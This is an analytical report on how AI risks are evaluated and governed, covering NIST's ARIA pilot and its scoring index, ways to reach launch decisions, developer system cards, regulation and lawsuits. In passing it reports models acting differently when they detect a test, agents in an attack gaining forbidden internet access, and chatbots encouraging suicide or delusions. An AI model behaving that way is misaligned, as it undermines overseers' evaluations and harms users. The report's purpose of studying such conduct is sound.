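The fullest public attempt to combine such different evidence is ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST programme that has completed one pilot. In its pilot plan, NIST proposed to study "the combined system of models and people".

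### Three tasks, each tested three ways

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each application could attempt one or more of three tasks. The tasks were to discuss a television series without giving away the plot (TV Spoilers), suggest meals to suit the user's diet (Meal Planner) and help to plan a trip (Pathfinder).

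The tasks are harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. In the instructions to red-teamers, a plot spoiler represents private or dangerous information. An unsuitable recipe represents the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and an invented landmark represents any false statement made with confidence.

Each application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, it received a short, fixed list of prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to make it break its guardrails, the rules about what it should share or withhold. In field testing, people used it as they might at home, and stopped when they felt they had the information they needed. Red-teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires about the application.

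Seven annotators reviewed 508 of the resulting dialogues and recorded, for example, broken guardrails and out-of-date information. They treated dialogues from all three levels the same way. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) explains that this makes differences between the levels easier to see.

### Rebuilding the index

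NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires in a Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. It converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher numbers mean more risk, and arranged the answers in a "measurement tree". The individual answers are at the bottom, and each point above them summarises the ones below it. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives the top score as the highest of the scores for the three testing levels. Every other summary is a mean, except for some medians in field testing.

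NIST (2025) published scores for three of the applications in enough detail to check these rules. In field testing, for example, users of application B gave answers that came to 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00 on five questions, and the median of those is 5.00. The annotators' seven scores for the same conversations have a mean of 3.58. Halfway between 3.58 and 5.00 is 4.29, which is B's score for field testing. B scored 2.29 in model testing and 3.55 in red-teaming, so its overall score is

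max(2.29, 3.55, 4.29) = 4.29

The same steps reproduce the published scores for A and C, apart from small rounding differences. The last row of this table shows what a plain average of the three levels would have given instead:

| | A (travel) | B (television) | C (meals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
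| Published score (the highest) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average of the three | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

Averaging would have lowered C's score to 4.16, slightly below B's current score. Taking the highest score prevents two fairly good results from offsetting a bad one.

But that protection applies only at the top of the tree. If annotators gave a 10 to one conversation in which an application provided dangerous instructions, and a 0 to the other 99, the average score for that question would be 0.1. Taking the highest score further up the tree could not recover the 10.

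Small choices earlier in the calculation can also change the overall score. If NIST had used the mean instead of the median for B's users, the user score would have been 3.33 and the field-testing score 3.46. Red-teaming would then have been B's worst level, and B's overall score would have been 3.55.

Greenberg and colleagues describe A's risk as low and that of the other two as moderate, but there is no pass mark. Schwartz and colleagues say that NIST doesn't define thresholds in its evaluations, and according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA is not a certification programme. The index therefore gives a single number, but a company with a score of 4.29 would still have to decide whether to launch, so the index by itself is not integration in the strict sense.

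NIST doesn't want people to rely on the top number. Its slides on the index describe the score as the whole tree, and Mark Przybocki, who heads the division responsible, told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is "often insufficient".

### Where the tests disagreed

The pilot was most informative where its tests disagreed. Application C had a risk score of 6.30 in model testing, but people who used it in field testing gave it only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may perform badly on single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask when they plan a meal.

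The first explanation looks insufficient given the detailed scores. Annotators also assessed the field-test conversations, and five of their questions were the same as in model testing. On those five, C averaged 6.30 in model testing and 2.84 in field testing. Users can't have caused that gap by being lenient, because they didn't answer those questions. Either the conversations were different, or the samples were too small to give a reliable score.

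Both are plausible. The model-testing list for Meal Planner had only eight prompts, seven of them about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Several begin with phrases like "Ok, thanks", as if continuing a conversation, and one contains only a remark that the user was expecting some cheese. An application that received this message on its own would have had little context for a response. Greenberg and colleagues also point out that C's high scores came from small samples.

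Even so, dismissing the 6.30 would be unwise, because two of the prompts concerned nut allergies and coeliac disease, where a wrong recipe can make someone seriously ill. Greenberg and colleagues had ratings from only 19 field testers, who asked about their own diets, so quite possibly nobody with either condition tried the application. A developer could find out more by repeating those prompts within full conversations and recruiting people who have the conditions. The developer would need both tests to see why this follow-up is worth doing, since the field test gave reason to question the prompts and the model test gave reason to look into allergies.

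Application B shows the reverse. It did fairly well in model testing, at 2.29, but its users gave it 5.00. On the five shared questions, the annotators' average was 2.29 in model testing and 2.88 in field testing, so most of the gap came from the users' answers. Users answered mainly on seven-point scales, such as "unhelpful" to "helpful". If NIST converted those scales in the obvious way, 5.00 is the midpoint, and the typical user found B neither helpful nor unhelpful. When the questionnaire asked whether B had revealed spoilers, the typical answer was "strongly disagree".

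B therefore seems to have been a rather mediocre source of information that protected secrets well, at least from ordinary users. Someone who saw only its validity and reliability risk score of 4.29 might well assume that it had leaked them. Schwartz and colleagues say that performance and risk should be considered separately, because a system can do its job well and still cause harm. The index combines them by counting unhelpfulness as risk.

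Combining different tests has some justification when assessing guardrails. An application could avoid every spoiler by refusing to discuss television, and NIST counts both withholding permitted information and releasing prohibited information as violations. But the two failures need opposite fixes, so a developer needs to know which one occurred.

### How much weight the pilot can bear

NIST warns that comparisons between the three applications are not meaningful, since each did a different task. A's lower score doesn't show that it is safer than C, because planning a trip to Baltimore may be easier than planning meals around allergies. The scores also have no margins of error. The TV Spoilers list had three prompts and the Pathfinder list had five, so one odd reply could change a model-testing score considerably.

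Some of the annotators' scores look doubtful too. For superfluous information, the applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red-teaming. Three applications doing different tasks are unlikely to have been so similar. The pilot had only 65 annotations in that category, so the similarity may come from the way NIST handled sparse data. Annotators also had difficulty judging guardrails, and couldn't tell whether one had been broken in 111 of the 741 cases where they reached that question.

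NIST also matched its questions to the index after collecting the answers. This lets researchers choose, even unintentionally, the questions that produce a tidy result. NIST plans to match them while designing future evaluations, and to explore weights and ways of showing uncertainty.

The index leaves out two questions that would have interested the company. Red-teamers rated how much effort it took to break each application, which matters a good deal to an attacker, but the index uses only their count of successful attacks and a rating of relevance. Field testers also said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. This was the closest the pilot came to measuring an outcome, but it recorded only what people intended, not whether they later became ill or missed a train.

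The stand-in tasks are a bigger problem for anyone worried about serious misuse. Developers train models hard to refuse requests for weapons instructions, but probably hardly train them at all to protect the ending of a comedy series. A criminal may also have much more to gain from getting past the safeguards than a red-teamer looking for a spoiler. A chatbot's success at withholding spoilers is therefore weak evidence that it would withhold dangerous information.

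ARIA's model testing is also very different from a capability evaluation such as Zero Energy. It is meant to confirm that an application can do what its developer claims, and the pilot did this with a few everyday requests, without trying to elicit dangerous abilities. The pilot showed that NIST could combine three ways of studying an application's ordinary reliability in one structure. No one has yet tested whether the same structure could include both a score from a hacking range and users' satisfaction, and the pilot did not cover effects on society, the third layer in Weidinger and colleagues' framework.

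### Four ways to reach a verdict

Suppose the company has two versions of its chatbot, Tutor and Flatterer. Tutor helps pupils learn and lonely people see more of their friends, but it can also guide a complete beginner through a break-in at a hospital. Flatterer is useless to criminals, but it writes pupils' essays for them and encourages lonely people to rely on it. On a risk scale from 0 to 10, Tutor scores 9 for misuse and 1 for harm to users, while Flatterer scores 1 for misuse and 9 for harm to users.

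| Design | Tutor | Flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | 5 | 5 |
| Worst score | 9 | 9 |
| Release gate for misuse, then a profile of scores | Stopped until its safeguards are good enough | Released with a poor profile |
| Safety case | Depends on the evidence about its safeguards | Depends on whether the case has to cover harm to users |

#### One average

Both versions average 5, the same as a mediocre chatbot that scores 5 on each test. The company could not tell from this average that the three need different repairs.

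Changing the weights would only change how much good tutoring it takes to offset easier break-ins. A plain average has the same problem. If the company had seven measures of harm to users and one of misuse, Tutor's average would be 2 and Flatterer's would be 8. Tutor would look like the safest chatbot the company had built, only because more of the tests covered things it does well. ImpactBench's results were similarly sensitive to weights, even though all its metrics concern a chatbot's conduct in conversation.

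Averaging works well when the scores are repeated measurements of the same thing. If two annotators score the same conversation for the same fault, their mean is usually better than either score alone. Averaging becomes a problem at higher levels of the assessment, where the scores being combined measure different things.

#### The worst score

A worst-case index, like the top level of CoRIx, flags both Tutor and Flatterer. It is clearly better than an average for a company that wants to avoid false reassurance. It still needs a common scale, because somebody has to decide that a 9 for misuse is as bad as a 9 for harm to users. Such scoring can be arbitrary. In the pilot, a user who was indifferent to B's television summaries contributed a risk score of 5 out of 10.

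The worst score also tends to rise as more tests are run. Suppose a chatbot's true risk is 3 on every test, and each test has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will average about 3.8 with three tests and about 4.5 with ten, although the chatbot is no riskier. Adding a test can never lower the worst score, so a developer judged by that score has a reason to test less. NIST reduces the problem by putting every application through the same three levels, but a noisy test can still determine the result, as may have happened with C.

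Improvement can also go unnoticed. If C's developer had halved C's risk in red-teaming and field testing, the published score would still have been 6.30.

#### A gate and then a profile

Under this design, the company sets limits on severe harms and launches the chatbot only if it stays within them. It then reports the remaining results as a profile, without adding them up. With a misuse score *T* and a limit *t*, the chatbot can be launched only if *T* ≤ *t*, however good the results for users are. The company does not release Tutor to the public until red-teaming shows that its safeguards work.

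Flatterer would pass a gate that covered only misuse. The warning in its profile would then help parents and schools only if they read it and acted on it. The company can partly address this by making the gate also cover a few severe harms to users, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts. More disputed behaviour, such as recommending courses to undecided adults, belongs in the profile.

A gate can be arbitrary near its limit, especially when the tests are imprecise. If the limit were 4 and the usual error were 1, there would be little real difference between chatbots that scored 3.9 and 4.1. It is safer to apply the limit to the upper end of the plausible range, so that limited evidence counts against a launch. For instance, a dozen hacking attempts that all failed wouldn't satisfy a gate that required a success rate below 5%, because the true rate could plausibly be higher.

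Profiles can be compared without weights. Greenberg and colleagues prove that measurement trees with the same structure and rules have a partial ordering, which means that only some pairs can be ranked. One tree counts as no riskier than another only if its score is no higher at every point. Even if B and C had done the same task, this rule would not have ranked them, because B did better in model testing and C did better in field testing. A buyer would have to decide which kind of testing mattered more, and a school with many allergic pupils might decide differently from a television company.

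#### A safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write them. The argument starts with a main claim, such as "opening this chatbot to the public will not cause unacceptable harm", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support or undermine.

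For Tutor, the company couldn't claim that the chatbot lacks the ability to help with a break-in. It would have to argue that its safeguards stop people from using that ability, and support this with red-teaming of the public version. An uplift study could show whether beginners make any progress with the safeguards on. The company would also need evidence that it could spot and stop an attack that got past the safeguards. If any of this evidence was missing, it might make a narrower claim, such as that the chatbot is safe for a few hundred approved security staff.

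The case for Flatterer depends on how the company words the main claim. A case about catastrophic misuse alone would succeed easily but would not cover the pupils and lonely users. If the claim includes harm to users, the benchmark results count against it, and the company would need an outcome study to show that those results are misleading.

A written argument can use evidence in any units, which none of the indices can. It would also require developers to explain conflicting results. Application C's developer, for example, couldn't report only the 6.30. It would have to explain why the field testing results were so much better, and a reviewer could reject the explanation.

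The weakness of a combined assessment is that its quality depends on the people who write and check it. The company wants to launch, so it will tend to notice evidence that supports launching. Reviewers also need access to internal information. METR's reviewers could challenge the reasoning in Anthropic's Risk Report partly because they had the internal version, which the public can't read.

Long arguments can also seem more certain than they are. If a case depends on four independent claims and the company is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 81% sure of the whole case. Writing the claims out separately at least lets the company calculate this.

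The best arrangement for the company's launch probably combines these designs, with a gate for severe harms, a safety case to justify each decision to let the chatbot through that gate, and a published profile for everything else. An index such as CoRIx would then be useful mainly for finding where the tests disagree.

### One testing programme or several

The four designs are ways to use results that already exist. Whether one team should produce all the results using the same tasks, as NIST did, is a separate question.

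The conflicts over B and C are the best argument for a shared programme. If one laboratory had tested C with prompts about hamburgers and another had watched people use a different meal planner, nobody could have said whether the prompts, the users or the applications caused the different results. Testing the same guardrail with both attacks and legitimate requests is also valuable. A stronger filter might stop more criminals but also turn away a nurse who asks about overdoses, and a team that only counted successful attacks would miss the second effect. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, likewise includes field testing and red-teaming in one set of activities for testing AI where people use it.

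Shared tasks have to be safe enough for volunteers, though, so specialists in hacking would have to give up the tasks that make their tests informative.

Secrecy also makes it hard to combine the tests. Schwartz and colleagues planned to anonymise ARIA's dialogues and publish them after each round, which would let outsiders check the annotations. A transcript of a successful attack on a hospital's network should not be published. NIST keeps such work separate. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and NIST (2026) says that its agreements with leading developers provide for confidential sharing of results. Readers couldn't check an index that combined secret and public results, and an index without the secret ones would be misleading about the harms that worry people most.

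A combined score also can't be calculated until the slowest test is finished. NIST published the design for ARIA in December 2024 and the pilot's results in November 2025, and a wait of about eleven months would be too long for most launch decisions.

The case for sharing resources between tests is strong where the same safeguard affects attackers and ordinary users, and much weaker elsewhere. The company could give its red-teamers and field testers the same version of the chatbot and the same rules on topics such as medicines, and have one group of annotators read both sets of conversations. Specialists could still run the tests of whether the model can break into a network. Most importantly, someone should see both sets of results before the launch and have the authority to ask for another test when the results conflict.

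### ARIA after the pilot

NIST originally planned to run repeated rounds of tests on applications submitted by developers around the world. By March 2026, its slides described ARIA as a source of resources for organisations that want to evaluate their own systems. In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. NIST has therefore moved some way from running the tests to explaining how others can run them.

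NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until October, takes a similar approach. It describes how an organisation can build an assessment from several tests chosen to fit its own aims. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The last of the framework's four stages is to "synthesize and interrogate" the results, which leaves room for judgement where CoRIx used a formula. Marks (2026), a risk consultant, welcomes this in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. He warns that organisations will be tempted to turn the framework into a pass mark anyway, and suggests that whenever they get a result, they ask what the evaluation didn't test.

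NIST has also started a separate programme for testing models without users. The AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST (2026) launched in July with three tests and results from one model, runs models on data their developers have never seen. NIST will publish a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty, which the pilot's index lacked. After trying to put several kinds of test into one index, NIST now has a public ranking for models, guidance for organisations that want to include people, and confidential national-security tests at CAISI.

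A hospital and a television company face different risks, which is a reason to let each organisation choose its own tests and weights. Przybocki expects future versions of ARIA to let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they are prepared to accept. But a developer that chooses its own tests and weights can choose them so that its chatbot passes, and a school that receives scores from two developers may not be able to compare them.

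## How developers, public institutes and regulators divide the work

Developers choose most of their own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies each new model. The cards cover subjects as different as weapons knowledge and conversations about suicide, but only some of the results can delay a launch.

### Results tied to a threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research, which OpenAI calls self-improvement. For each, OpenAI distinguishes between the evaluations it used to judge the model against a threshold and "additional informational assessments".

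The distinction is useful because some tests are too new or too small to base a decision on. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test called Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If the model made one yes-or-no prediction per result, it would get at least 14 right about one time in ten by guessing at random.

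*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the models' card, reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also rated Astra High for self-improvement, a level none of its earlier released models had reached. None of these ratings stopped the launch, which depended on the safeguards. The evidence on the safeguards was mixed. OpenAI found that the models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, and it adjusted what they would refuse in high-risk areas.

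OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes stricter internal checks, with new "blocking" alignment evaluations that come before any internal use of a model. OpenAI also paused internal work that didn't yet have the required safeguards. Anthropic's August Risk Report likewise describes the company's review process before internal deployment. Testing this early makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had never planned to release the main model involved.

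Anthropic launched its newest model on 9 November in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. A dangerous ability therefore affects who can use the model as well as whether Anthropic releases it.

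Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers the synthesis of known weapons and CB-2 the synthesis of novel ones. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence, which came from an exercise where people used the model to work on two research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for results produced with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

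Those figures are judgements about what would have happened without AI, and METR's programmers got that kind of judgement badly wrong. No plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These scores are better evidence than the figures, because graders could judge the plans directly.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed it. This is a fair complaint. Evidence like this requires expert judgement, but Anthropic could say in advance that, for example, a feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing the threshold. Otherwise it can raise its standard a little each time a model improves.

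He disagrees with Anthropic about automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cited, as one reason for reassurance, internal measures that did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR has since estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. If doubling is the limit, the central estimate is just below it and the upper estimate is well above, so a company that wanted uncertainty to count against a launch would treat the limit as crossed.

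### What happens after a bad wellbeing result

In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add some human-centred tests to its baseline safety testing. The baseline tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and would now also cover other mental-health emergencies, such as psychosis or mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

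OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the version OpenAI launched on 3 October. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health. OpenAI builds these tests from difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often either version broke the policy across all conversations. Language models graded the replies, and OpenAI created the policy, the tests and the model, so an outside check would be useful.

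A developer can run a baseline test without making release depend on the result. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI writes that it tests difficult conversations without the product's other safeguards, to make sure the model itself "meets our safety bar". But its description of the tests doesn't give a score for that bar, so although a bad result might well delay a launch, a parent reading the card couldn't tell how bad it would have to be.

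The list of tests has kept growing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* introduced the company's first tests for users under 18. By September these covered six areas: self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, sexual content, age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, and gore. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes MentalHealthBench and simulated conversations with users in distress alongside tests of jailbreaks and deception. OpenAI publishes both kinds of result together but doesn't merge them into one score.

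Anthropic's cards have a similar division. The company assigns a model's chemical and biological abilities to a named level, but mostly compares its wellbeing results with those of an earlier model. For example, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 on child safety and mental health. Such comparisons would reveal a sudden decline, but similar results are reassuring only if the earlier model's were good enough.

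Before launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic found that the model's replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. It dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt on its own website, claude.ai. The change was quick and probably helped people who use the website. But other businesses that build chatbots on the same model write their own system prompts, so their users may not benefit.

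There are good reasons for handling many wellbeing problems by repairing them instead of delaying a launch. A developer can change a system prompt in a day, while it can't take back instructions for a weapon. Small differences in rare behaviour are also hard to measure before launch. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI compared versions in live use and found that bad replies in sensitive conversations were so rare that its early measurements had wide error bars. Suppose one version gives a harmful reply in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and another in 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly

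(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

independent conversations with each version. OpenAI continued measuring after launch, partly to decide whether to send some conversations to safer models.

This reasoning is much weaker for the worst harms to users. Changing a system prompt can't undo a user's death after a chatbot encouraged him to kill himself. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish a limit on how much of that behaviour is acceptable in a demanding set of test conversations, as they publish capability thresholds for weapons risks.

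### Who checks the developers

In the September card's table of contents, OpenAI lists outside evaluations of alignment by UK AISI and Apollo Research, a firm that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. UK AISI also tested how easily monitors could follow the model's reasoning. OpenAI names no outside evaluator in the headings for health and mental health. Anthropic's newest card includes tests of capabilities and alignment by METR and UK AISI. Transluce's special access to several companies' chatbots shows that outsiders can check mental-health behaviour too, but judging by the cards, independent checks seem much more established on the technical side.

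Even with good access, people can disagree about what a result means. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines a figure from the Mythos 5.2 card. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, Anthropic's method found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the audit's good results.

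UK AISI has the broader portfolio of the two main government institutes. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, lists four areas: misuse, autonomous systems, safeguards and societal impacts. The societal impacts area included whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe and beneficial. The institute has continued to do both human-centred and technical work. Its researchers took part in the 2026 persuasion experiments with elite debaters, and it built the Zero Energy cyber range.

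The institute also proposed a way to fit slow studies of people into a short period before release. Automated tests would come first and take one or two weeks, including checks and reporting. Surprising or worrying results would lead to another week or two of closer work by staff. A large jump in ability would justify several weeks of expert red-teaming, perhaps with an uplift study. This saves money, but a harm that automated tests can't detect would never reach the later stages. The institute considers it an open question how well results from the cheap tests can replace results from the expensive ones.

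Its American counterpart, CAISI, concentrates on national security, but its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) also measured how often the Chinese developer's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. This tested what the models wrote, whereas the British persuasion experiments measured whether people changed their minds. A different group at NIST, where CAISI is based, ran ARIA with ordinary users. The US government therefore has both kinds of expertise, but in separate groups.

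UK AISI has never claimed to certify models. It wrote that the science was too immature for an evaluator to say confidently that a system was safe, and it has no power to block a launch. The US government has intervened more forcefully. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order had called for voluntary government access to models before release, but in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose details of the arrangement. Outsiders can't tell whether or how test results affect these decisions.

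Charities run some of the most visible checks on children's products. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor in all six of the company's under-18 categories. Both findings could be correct, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still not be safe enough for teenagers. Common Sense Media can warn parents, but it tested the product when it was already on sale and has no power to withdraw it.

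### What the rules require

The main rules written for general-purpose models deal mostly with catastrophes. Other laws deal with chatbots' effects on their users and require very different evidence.

| Rule | Harm covered | Main duties | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation | Evaluate the model, normally with outside evaluators, and report to the EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act; the European Commission can seek a model's withdrawal |
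| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; report serious incidents within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| California SB 243 | Harm to users of companion chatbots | Maintain and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm; remind children to take breaks | Injured users can sue |

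The EU Code is the most demanding about testing. It is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess a model's risks throughout its life and to release it only if they judge those risks acceptable. Each developer sets its own standard for acceptable risk but must justify that standard to the AI Office.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tested whether familiar benchmarks could supply the evidence. They used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the Code's list of 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that matter for severe risk. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the six benchmarks tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy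 itself or carry out AI research on its own.

Developers and UK AISI may still test for those dangers in specialised evaluations, which Prandi and colleagues didn't examine. They chose widely used general benchmarks, and the exam questions in MMLU made up 59% of the total. The share of questions counted as testing whether a model makes things up may also be too high, since almost any factual exam question can count as such a test. Their findings do show that a developer couldn't comply with the Code just by submitting its scores on well-known exams.

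The Code's list is also mostly technical. It includes manipulation and discriminatory bias but has no entry for emotional dependence or lost learning. Prandi and colleagues note that the Code's idea of systemic risk extends to severe threats to public health across the EU. A chatbot that worsened the mental health of millions of teenagers might qualify, but a developer could easily read the list and never test for it.

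SB 53 sets a higher bar for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a thousand separate suicides would not qualify. The law doesn't set a pass mark either, but it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This can make a company's own release gate legally binding, which is an improvement on a promise. It also gives the company a reason to word the gate vaguely, which makes Mowshowitz's complaint about unstated thresholds more important.

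The RAISE Act adds faster reporting. Neither law requires an independent audit, but Illinois will require one every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Outside auditors could then check whether developers followed their own rules.

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to prevent replies that encourage suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services, but it sets no test that a chatbot must pass before release. From July 2027, operators must also report how many such referrals they made in the previous year. That number will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in distress, that the chatbot had become better at detecting distress, or that it was giving a helpline number to users who didn't need one. A regulator would learn more if operators also had clinicians read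 a random sample of conversations and count the missed crises and needless referrals.

### Two sets of lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports accusations that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

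California's suit of 16 November is about the attack on Hugging Face, which the state considers a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations in either set of cases are true.

Human-centred benchmarks measure the behaviour in the first set of cases, and technical tests measure the behaviour in the second. Their results would also serve different purposes as evidence. In the cases about users, a benchmark might show that a model often encouraged delusions, but it couldn't show that the chatbot caused a particular person's breakdown. It would be more relevant to what OpenAI knew when it called the product safe. The August 2025 model's low mental-health score is of limited use in showing what OpenAI knew, because the company created the test for the October update. A score from before the August launch would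 have been much more useful.

In the Hugging Face case, transcripts already show what the agents did, so the argument is more likely to be about what OpenAI should have expected. In May, staff noticed forbidden internet access, which may matter more than any benchmark score.

Lawsuits of this kind could discourage testing, because a company that finds a problem through testing creates a record that a plaintiff can use, while one that never tested can say it didn't know. Requiring tests reduces this temptation, but current rules require them mainly for catastrophic risks. SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal users but not to test, before release, whether the chatbot follows it.

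### Specialists and a shared review

Some technical work has to stay with specialists. UK AISI points out that detailed models of how an attack could happen often depend on highly sensitive information about methods and possible attackers. A psychologist running a study in schools doesn't need that information, and every extra person who has it makes a leak more likely. The skills needed for this technical work also don't transfer easily.

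Independence is a weaker reason for separating the two kinds of test. Evaluators need to be independent of the company that sells the chatbot, but not of people who study its other effects. A single outside body could employ both biologists and clinicians, as UK AISI's early portfolio suggests. However, national security might take most of that body's money and attention, and a separate body for users' welfare would be better protected from that.

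Two separate teams can each assume that a problem is the other's responsibility. A teenager who asks how to take an illegal drug, for example, is both breaking the rules and at risk. A misuse team might score the chatbot on whether it refused, while a wellbeing team might want it to keep him talking, warn him about an overdose and encourage him to speak to an adult. Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless replies to single requests than Opus 5 did, and the drop was mainly in replies about illegal substances. The two teams would probably want different fixes.

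One team's fix can also cause trouble for the other. Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms. That may have been the right choice, but it also blocks some people with legitimate requests, such as a student doing security homework.

Outside evaluators also have a practical reason to cooperate. They need access to the product as people use it, anonymised data about that use, and sometimes a version without safeguards. Transluce and METR each obtained access for their own projects. If a developer agreed standard access terms, a university studying loneliness wouldn't have to negotiate its own, and it could get the consumer app and usage data but not the version without safeguards.

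A simple way for the company in the example to avoid overlooking risks would be to keep a single list of them and name a person responsible for each one at the review before launch. The cyber specialists could report that the chatbot had crossed a threshold without revealing how they attacked it. The person responsible for risks to teenagers could then ask whether the new filter would block a pupil looking for help.
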